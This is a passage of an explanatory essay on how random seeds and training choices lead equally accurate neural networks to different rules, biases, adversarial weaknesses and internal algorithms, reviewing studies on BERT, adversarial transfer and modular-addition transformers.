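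| Measure | F | Estimated share from the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 1.71 | 3% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 20.18 | 49% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% |
| MNLI with spelling errors added | 25.11 | 55% |
| Gender association, sentence similarity | 9.66 | 30% |
| Gender association, pronouns | 7.91 | 26% |

These shares are rough estimates because they come from only five pretrainings. On HANS, most of the variation seems to come from fine-tuning, so a better pretrained network would not protect its users from an unlucky fine-tuning run. For spelling errors, pretraining and fine-tuning contribute about equally to the variation.

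The gender measures come from two other tasks. In the first, networks rate how similar two sentences are. D'Amour and colleagues compared the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the rating when "man" replaced "woman". They did this for many occupations and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. Across the 100 networks the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the networks rated ordinary sentence pairs about equally well. In the second task, networks decide whom a pronoun refers to. The correlation with the same statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

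Accuracy on the ordinary test was at most weakly related to these correlations, so a network does not need strong gender associations to do the task well. But even the lowest correlations were clearly positive, so choosing another seed could weaken the association but not remove it.

The five pretrained networks also differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test of whether language models prefer stereotyped sentences to equally sensible alternatives, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points. The scores of the top six models in the public ranking spanned a smaller range, even though those models differed in design, size and training data.

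### Why small differences can produce separate groups

Random starting weights need not produce distinct kinds of network. In the two-weight model, training never changes the difference between the weights, so the final weights vary smoothly if the starting weights do. But in networks with more layers, a small initial difference between weights can grow during training.

Suppose that the first input of a model represents word order and the second word overlap. Both equal 1 in every training example, and so does the target. With one weight per input, a start at (0.10, 0.12) ends at (0.49, 0.51), so the model uses both inputs almost equally. Now let each input pass through its own chain of three weights, so that its effect on the output is their product. The three weights in the first chain all start at a = 0.10 and those in the second at b = 0.12. The derivative for each weight contains the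 product of the other two weights in its chain, which makes the stronger chain grow faster. If the steps are very small, training preserves the quantity

1/a − 1/b

The difference starts at 10 − 8.33 = 1.67. Training ends when a³ + b³ = 1, and the only solution with the same difference has a³ ≈ 0.05 and b³ ≈ 0.95. The trained model relies almost entirely on word overlap. Exchanging the two starting values reverses the result. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but when only the first input is present, one outputs 0.05 and the other 0.95.

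BERT is far more complicated, so this only illustrates how competition can produce groups. Once one rule accounts for the training examples, the network has little error left from which to learn another. McCoy and colleagues similarly attribute their results to many local minima that the network is about equally likely to reach, so that small chance differences determine where it ends up. They suggest giving networks stronger inductive biases, or training them on data that cover more grammatical constructions.

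### Two regions, neither with the right rule

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found such groups among the same 100 networks. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs along the straight line between the weights of every two networks. For each line they computed the convexity gap, the highest loss barrier between any two points on it. This measure detects a hump in the middle of a line even when the loss there is no higher than at the ends.

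Grouping the networks by this measure gave one cluster of 88 and another of 12. Juneja and colleagues formed the clusters without using HANS, but average accuracy on its difficult overlap pairs was 30.1% in the larger cluster and 9.6% in the smaller. The two regions correspond to different faulty rules. Networks in the smaller cluster treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger one followed a less crude rule that took account of grammatical structure, but they tended to accept any complete part of the premise as true, which is another of the HANS shortcuts.

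*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of these networks, describes splitting them by region as essentially equivalent to splitting them by their score on the overlap pairs. The averages and spreads that Juneja and colleagues report do not support so close a match. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger cluster, and cluster membership explains many of the worst scores but only about 29% of the variance across all 100 networks. A network's distance from the centre of each cluster predicted its score better than cluster membership did.

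The ordinary test also showed a small difference between the regions, with the smaller cluster averaging 83.9% on MNLI and the larger 84.4%. A researcher with 100 networks can detect that half-point difference, but a single network's score of 83.9% gives no reason to suspect that it ignores word order.

Longer training may not move such a network to the better cluster. Juneja and colleagues tracked 100 fine-tuning runs on a second task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Some networks near the border moved to the better cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster moved further in. Reordering the units did not remove the barriers either. The matching algorithm left every unit in place, although it could have missed a better order.

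The pattern does not hold for every task or model. On a test of grammatical acceptability, only one of 48 networks lay outside the main region, and it did better than all the others on unfamiliar sentences. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, was more accurate on the overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters.

The clusters also largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier first, with the pretrained weights frozen, and then trained the whole network. The first step has a single bowl-shaped loss, so every run begins the second step from a similar place. Removing the barriers made the networks more alike, but their HANS scores changed only slightly.

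### Training data that leave the choice open

McCoy and colleagues' suggestion about training data is easiest to test when researchers control every training sentence. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. One rule for doing this is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, and another is to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules move "will" in "the dog will chase the cat that can swim". For "the dog that can swim will bark", the first rule produces the ungrammatical "can the dog that swim will bark?" and the second produces the correct "will the dog that can swim bark?"

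The training questions fitted both rules, while the stress test contained only sentences on which the rules differ. A network with the correct rule should score 100%, and one that always moves the first auxiliary should score 0%. The networks also learned to copy statements word for word. Copying a statement does not reveal which verb to move in a question, so Qin and colleagues could use the copying task to show some networks centre-embedded sentences. In these, a clause interrupts the main one, as in the sentence about the barking dog.

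Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks from different seeds on each set of data, and all of them scored 100% on ordinary questions. None of the 50 learned the correct rule when the data had no centre-embedded sentences to copy, but most did when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. The researchers think the interruptions in these sentences force a network to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun, because the nearest noun is often the wrong one.

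When a tenth of the copied sentences had no interruption, the networks that settled clustered around 100% or 0% on the stress test. Others never settled, and their stress-test accuracy swung up and down while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving versions of each network every 2,000 steps over 300,000 steps and averaging the change in stress-test accuracy from one version to the next. For a network that never settles, when to stop training is another arbitrary choice, and it can matter as much as the seed.

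The networks memorised individual patterns when the data contained few distinct sentence structures, and tended to adopt a general rule when it contained many. At intermediate levels of variety, their behaviour was unstable and differed between seeds. With some seeds, the networks failed to settle whatever the mixture of data.

In these experiments, the seed's influence depended on the data. When the evidence for one rule was strong enough, nearly every run adopted it, even if it was the wrong rule. The seed mattered most when the data supported two rules about equally. The networks were small and used a vocabulary of only 72 words, so the results don't show which proportions would produce a split in ordinary text.

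### A similar split in vision

The same kind of split occurs when pretrained vision networks learn an abstract relation. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. The best had been pretrained on captioned pictures with a method called CLIP. After fine-tuning on pairs of random squiggles, the median network of five was 97% to 99% accurate on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, none of which it had seen in fine-tuning. But one of the five did much worse on all three. Of five networks with another design, fine-tuned on handwritten characters, two did much worse.

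Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the training pictures, because the pretrained weights were the same in every run. However, they also attached a new classifier to each network. If the seed set the classifier's starting weights, as in the BERT experiments, those varied too. The results show that fixed pretrained weights do not guarantee a consistent outcome, but not what caused the difference. One failure in five runs also leaves the true failure rate very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 72%.

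### Failed runs and newer evidence

Some fine-tuning runs fail in ways that an ordinary test reveals. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. Average agreement between two runs ranged from 68% on a small task about causes and effects to 98% on judging whether film reviews were positive. No seed was consistently the best, including 42, which many programmers use out of habit.

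The low agreement on some tasks probably reflects failed runs more than different rules. On one small inference task, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Three runs near 85% and two near 47%, about the level of guessing, would give almost the same figures. In a second set of runs on that task, accuracy averaged 84.0%. Checking the held-out score will catch a run that has learned nothing, but not a network that has learned the overlap rule.

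Where training went well, the runs again shared many mistakes. On a set of yes-or-no questions, each network was wrong on about 15% of the examples, but two networks disagreed on only 5.2%. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a different result, on recognising paraphrases. They report that two networks with an average accuracy of 90.3% were both right on only 52.3% of examples. That cannot be correct if both figures refer to the same test, because two such networks must both be right on at least 80.6%.

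RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is tiny by 2026 standards, and Zhou and colleagues call for tests on larger models. Earlier results do not clearly indicate what such tests would show. Jordan found the larger BERT less stable than the smaller one, while RoBERTa's longer pretraining was associated with better HANS scores and no clear clusters. But Kwok and colleagues found in 2025 that longer pretraining sometimes made a language model's later training less stable.

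## Adversarial examples: weaknesses that separately trained networks share

The fine-tuned copies of BERT shared most of their ordinary mistakes, and a mistake that every run makes is hard to blame on the seed. Adversarial examples, the best-known form of brittleness, also raise the question of whether the seed is to blame. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such alterations for every image they tried. In one set of photographs, hardly visible changes made a network label every picture an ostrich. They concluded that these alterations are "not a random artifact of learning", although they wrote that it would be natural to expect the exact alterations to be accidents of a particular training run.

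### How tiny changes add up

A classifier does not need hidden layers to have this weakness, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a short calculation. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of 150,528 input values, the number in a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raise each input by 0.007 where its weight is positive, and lower it by 0.007 where its weight is negative. Each change adds only 0.00007 to the score, but together they add about 10.5. For n inputs, changes of size ε and weights of average size m,

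change in score = ε × m × n

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their total is typically about ε × m × √n, which is 0.03 here, or 388 times less. A classifier can therefore cope well with noisy photographs and still fail when the changes line up with its weights. Networks with hidden layers behave almost linearly over such short distances, so roughly the same calculation applies to them.

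The formula holds whether the data or chance determined the weights. But if the data gave two networks similar weights, an image altered to fool one may also fool the other, which researchers call transfer. If the signs of their weights are unrelated, the alteration has no more effect on the second network than random noise.

The two-weight model from the beginning has both kinds of weakness. Its three runs ended at the weights (1, 1), (1.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 1.6). Raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2 in every run, because the training data fixed the response to that change. Raising the first input by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the outputs by 0, 0.08 and −0.12, because the starting weights determined the response to this change.

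### A model in which chance picks the weak direction

D'Amour and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Its output is

f(x) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + … + θ_N σ(w_N·x)

where σ is the ReLU in their calculations. The weights w into the hidden units are random and never change, so training adjusts only the outgoing weights θ. The correct answer is a linear function of the inputs. When the network has more hidden units than training examples, many settings of θ fit perfectly, and the smallest one wins, as it does in gradient descent from zero. The proof applies in the limit where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples all grow without bound in fixed proportions.

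In that limit, two networks with independent random weights have the same error on ordinary inputs, but their predictions differ nearly as much as is possible for two networks with that error. D'Amour and colleagues then chose a single shift, small compared with the inputs, to harm one particular network, and added it to every test input. That network's error roughly tripled, while the error of an independent network hardly rose.

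So chance alone can give equally accurate networks different weak directions. But this model leaves an unusual amount to chance, because the random features in its first layer never adapt to the data. In an ordinary network, training changes that layer too, which could make separately trained networks more alike.

Chance can also affect how vulnerable a trained network is. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a difference of 83 percentage points in provable resistance to small input changes between the best and worst of ten seeds. That measure does not show whether the networks share the same weaknesses, and a failed proof does not mean that an attack would succeed.

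### Examples that fool other networks

Szegedy's team tested whether separately trained networks share weaknesses by splitting the MNIST digits into two halves of 30,000 images and training three small networks. Networks A and B had different sizes but learned from the same half. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the other half. The team searched for the smallest change to each test image that fooled one network, then showed the altered images to the others. They also tried enlarging the same changes from a typical size of 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1.

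| Images altered to fool | Shown to | Errors, smallest change | Errors, enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same images) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A (same images) | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C (other images) | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A (other images) | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C (other images) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B (other images) | 8.2% | 50% |

Random noise of either size produced error rates below 3%, so even the smallest adversarial changes transferred a little. It is not surprising that they transferred at low rates, because the smallest change that fools a network moves the image only just across that network's border between two labels. In the two-weight model, the shift that most efficiently raises the output of (1.4, 0.6) has 66% as much effect on the output of (0.4, 1.6), so it has to be about 1.5 times as large to move the second output as far. Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their changes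 about 1.7 times.

Transfer was much stronger between networks trained on the same images, so some of the shared weakness depends on which images happen to be in the training set. The selection of images is also a form of chance, but it would affect every run on those images. None of these comparisons changed only the random seed.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks that differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights, the batches of data and the units that training temporarily switched off. They then combined the networks into an ensemble. It misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve together and 87.9% of digits altered to fool a single member, so most of the other eleven must have shared that member's weakness. The changes were larger than in Szegedy's experiment, up to 0.25 per pixel, but people could still read the digits.

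Their results for a classifier without hidden layers are even harder to attribute to the random seed. The classifier told threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% on altered digits. The loss of such a classifier is shaped like a single bowl, so training moves towards much the same solution from any starting weights.

When a deep network and a classifier without hidden layers both misclassified an altered digit, they also chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce. They acknowledged that this does not explain every shared mistake.

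### Fragile features in the data

A different explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in image x. The pattern is useful if

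average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if this average stays positive even after the most damaging permitted change to each image. Suppose a shape has strength 1 in cats and −1 in dogs, a faint texture has strength 0.1 and −0.1, and permitted changes can shift either strength by 0.2. In the worst case, the average for the shape falls to 0.8, but the average for the texture falls to −0.1. The texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it gives a network no reason to ignore the texture.

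To test this, the researchers slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training image so that a trained network mistook it for another category, then relabelled the image as that category. Every image in a category received the same wrong label, so all the cats might be labelled "dog". The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

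The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, whereas guessing would give 10% and a network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. Learning from the visible shapes would have led the new network to call cats dogs, and alterations that only exploited quirks of the first network should have taught it nothing about real dogs. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned category.

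In another version, the wrong labels were random, and the new network scored 63.3%. That result is weaker evidence because, as the researcher Gabriel Goh pointed out, a small alteration can also add a trace of a robust pattern. The visible shapes conflict with that trace when the wrong labels are fixed, but not when they are random.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the patterns that a robust network used. Ordinary training on this set produced networks that were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial changes. Random starting weights and gradient descent therefore don't produce the same vulnerability on every dataset.

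If fragile patterns in the data make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, separately trained networks should share this weakness because they learn similar patterns. In one experiment, researchers trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

### One network, both kinds of weakness

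The experiment with mislabelled images drew several replies. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another version, a network trained on pictures of clothes that another network had labelled as digits recognised real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace argued that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that a new network can learn from this information even when the images are unaltered.

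*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) weakens that objection by showing that not every consistent set of wrong answers from one network is enough to teach another. Nakkiran looked for image changes that fooled one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random starts, kept giving the right answer. He then tested the altered images on newly trained networks and repeated the experiment with mislabelled images. He limited either the change to each pixel or the overall change to the image.

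| Kind of example | Limit on | Fooled the original network | Fooled a new network | Ordinary test accuracy after training on the mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Usual | Whole image | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Run-specific | Each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Run-specific | Whole image | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the intended wrong label. The same network thus had some weaknesses that new training runs shared and others that were almost entirely its own. The usual search mostly finds shared weaknesses, but when Nakkiran looked for run-specific ones, he found them for nearly every image.

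*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) agreed with critics that adversarial examples can also come from flaws in a network. It added that the data need not be the only cause, since some fragile patterns may be learnable only by certain architectures. It also used Nakkiran's result to answer Wallace's claim that consistent labels are enough for a new network to learn from. The first network gave the run-specific examples their wrong labels just as consistently, yet a new network learned almost nothing useful from them. This is a good answer to Wallace, and it strengthens the link between transfer and patterns in the data.

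Overfitting can cause weaknesses that come neither from useful patterns nor from the seed. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black images from white ones when a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A simple classifier for this task could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 reversed almost every answer. The cause was overfitting, which could affect every run.

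The boundary between the two kinds of example is probably gradual. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a continuous spectrum, but reports that the two ends responded very differently to random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes. About 86% of the examples chosen not to transfer went back to their original label, while most ordinary adversarial examples did not.

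### The same function with different internal activity

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an adversarial change transfers between networks depends on where it is made. They considered two networks that compute the same function. The first has output w·h, where h lists the activity of its hidden units. In the second, a rotation mixes the hidden activity, and the outgoing weights compensate. Any change to the image affects both outputs equally. But adding the same numbers δ directly to the hidden activity can change the outputs by different amounts, w·δ in the first network and w·(Qδ) in the second, where Q is a rotation.

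If Q is random and δ is the most harmful change for the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first has mean zero and variance 1/H, where H is the number of hidden units. With 512 units, the second effect is typically about 4% as large as the first, and it is as likely to help as to harm.

They then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the seed. Changes to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to find them. Changes to the hidden activity mostly failed on other networks, though they had some success in the first layer. The permitted changes were fairly large, and each had to work on 20 images at once, so the result may not hold for the smallest changes. Still, it fits the earlier finding that networks can learn similar functions with very different weights.

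A more recent theory, set out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attributes adversarial examples to overlap between features, which occurs because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. For example, three features in two dimensions can point 120° apart, but fully activating one then lowers the reading of each of the other two by 0.5. In this account, an adversarial change activates many overlapping features at once. The average overlap was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

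This mechanism may be compatible with fragile features in the data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) examined adversarial training, in which a network also learns from altered images with their correct labels. In artificial data where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those, leaving fewer to overlap. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. The mechanism could explain transfer only if separate networks overlapped their features in similar ways.

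### What transfer can and cannot show

If an example fools networks that differ only in the seed, the shared weakness does not come from the seed. It may come from the data, the architecture or an inductive bias of the training method, all of which the networks share. Training each network on a different half of MNIST rules out dependence on particular images, but both halves contain the same kind of handwriting. If the architectures also differ, the training method is still a possible cause.

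The training method can greatly affect how vulnerable a network is. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, so the data alone did not make the original vulnerability inevitable. But adversarial training may also make the remaining weaknesses more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the image regions in which classifiers were vulnerable. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even with different architectures, and the transfer of adversarial examples followed the same pattern. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) covers 36 architectures and also reports that examples made with adversarially trained networks transfer much better than those made with ordinary ones.

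Adversarial examples transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers in the 2026 comparison, whereas Nakkiran found transfer rates of 52.1% and 82.5%. His networks all had the same architecture, which may explain part of the difference. The strength of the changes may also matter, as it did for Szegedy's digits.

If an adversarial example fails to transfer, that is therefore weak evidence that the weakness is specific to one training run. The change may have been too small, or a change made using another source network might have worked. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested classifiers that separate real pictures from manipulated ones, and found that using a single source network can greatly understate how vulnerable a detector is. Even without the sources most closely related to the target in architecture or training data, the best combined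 result was an average success rate of 64.48%.

Adversarial examples can transfer between networks at high average rates, but Katzir and Elovici (2021), as cited in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would fool an unseen network. The seed may therefore still affect which altered images fool a network, just as it affects which ordinary photographs the network gets wrong.

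## Small transformers doing modular addition: the same answers by different internal methods

Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing a sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Nobody can test an image classifier on every possible photograph, so two classifiers that seem to agree may still differ somewhere. When two modular addition networks agree on every pair, researchers can look inside them to see whether they also work the same way.

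Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on 30% of the pairs. In a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, an attention step combines information from different positions in a sequence, here the two numbers, and a layer of ordinary hidden units follows. The networks memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes, but the main one learned to answer the other pairs only after around 10,000, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

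After training, five networks with different seeds gave the same answer to every pair. Their average test loss was at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so one mistake among the roughly 8,900 test pairs would have made the average more than 300 times higher.

### Adding angles

The networks place the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It then adds two angles, x and y, with the identities

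cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The calculation is easier to do by hand on a clock face, with 12 numbers and k = 1. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the sine is −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1, which is 10 + 3 modulo 12.

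The network gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

where w = 2πk/113. The right answer scores 1, but one circle leaves some wrong answers very close behind. With k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If a network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and the wrong one 0.008. Nanda and colleagues' networks each combined three to five frequencies, and the frequencies depended on the seed.

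| Run | Frequencies used | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ |

None of the 56 distinct frequencies appears in more than two of the five networks. When Nanda and colleagues removed a network's own frequencies from its output, the network did no better than guessing. Removing everything else lowered the loss, which is good evidence that the networks rely on these frequencies.

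The task gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant only reshuffles the numbers, and all the sums remain correct. A circle with frequency 14 is therefore a circle with frequency 1 on which the numbers have been relabelled. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough ReLU network can add correctly with any chosen non-zero frequencies. However, changing the frequencies also changes the scores of the wrong answers, which merely reordering the hidden units would not do.

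### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the clock and describes another, the pizza. The paper used addition modulo 59, but the clock face illustrates the pizza method too. The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling that gives 390°, which is the same as 30°.

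The clock method has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. Its weakness is pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score includes an extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

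score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza method therefore gives the right answer a score of 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, while the clock method gives it 1 for both.

Zhong and colleagues used this contrast to tell the methods apart. They took the standard deviation of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged it over all differences, and divided it by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the score depends almost entirely on a − b, as in the pizza method. Their typical pizza network had a value of 0.17 and their typical clock network 0.85. They also compared how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

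A formula can fit a network's outputs fairly well and still describe the wrong method. For the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the scores from single circles, and the pizza formula explained about 99%. A researcher who knew only the clock method might have accepted the clock formula as correct.

The choice of method depends strongly on the architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found mostly pizzas when it was weak and mostly clocks when it was strong. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock. They write that small changes in initialisation can also alter the method, but they chose the attention strength at random for each run in their main experiments, so the results do not show how often the seed alone does this. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990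 on the same measure, well into the clock range, whatever the seed or learning rule. Activity in the first hidden layer still varied between seeds, with an average similarity of only 0.57 under the standard rule, where 1 is a perfect match.

Networks can also use methods other than the clock and the pizza. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of their deeper ones, met their strict criterion for a circle, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular arrangements a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Some of the transformers that did not meet the criterion arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the methods these transformers use for later study.

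Networks that use different methods can also fail differently when someone alters the network rather than the input. With one of its circles left, the pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly and failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, although a footnote gives 99.7% for what seem to be the same circles. The clock network answered every pair correctly with three circles.

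### The same family of methods on other tasks

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, and modular addition is one such rule. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups, with four seeds for each. They also trained 50 networks to predict the result of combining any two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects.

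A matrix can represent each rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The simplest version uses one number, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. This rules out only half of the 120 answers, so a network also needs larger matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks multiplied such matrices. The clock method is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

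The kinds of matrix, their number and the order in which the networks learned them all varied between seeds. The choice was not completely random, since the 50 networks most often used two kinds, typically the single number and one of the two four-dimensional kinds, and none used the six-dimensional kind. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but differ in the details. Under strong universality, they would all learn the same features and circuits.

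Even the shared principle is in dispute. Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found a different method, based on sorting the elements into subsets called cosets. McCracken and colleagues say this refutes the claim that matrix multiplication is universal.

### One method at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how several remainders can identify a number. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

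A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a hidden unit can narrow down the answer in a similar way, because it is active only for numbers on one part of its circle. Units with other frequencies rule out other numbers, until only the right answer fits well. McCracken and colleagues give a formula for how many frequencies this takes. For addition modulo 113, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer will beat every other by at least a tenth of its own score. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, as did the number of frequencies in their trained networks.

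Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped first-layer hidden units by frequency and examined the sums these units receive before applying the ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation and formed the disc expected from the pizza method. They conclude that the clock method, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in practice. The architecture still mattered, because a design that feeds the two numbers to the hidden units separately produced a four-dimensional, doughnut-shaped arrangement.

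This is strong evidence that the two networks begin the calculation in the same way. It doesn't rule out the difference Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs, which depend on the whole network. McCracken and colleagues' general method starts from randomly chosen frequencies, so it is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the frequencies change with the seed. A more abstract description covers more runs, but it gives less information about what a particular unit does in any one run.

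### Analysing the same language model twice

Circles also occur in large language models. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 to add numbers, months and weekdays. These periods suit decimal numbers, so they may be less arbitrary than those learned with a prime modulus, but evidence from one model is not enough to show that.

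Most of what a language model represents has no such simple mathematical form. To look for it, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on the language model's internal activity. It approximates each list of activity values x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction the autoencoder learned, and each f is the strength of that direction for the current input. The directions far outnumber the values in x, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Researchers call the directions features and interpret them by looking at the text that activates them.

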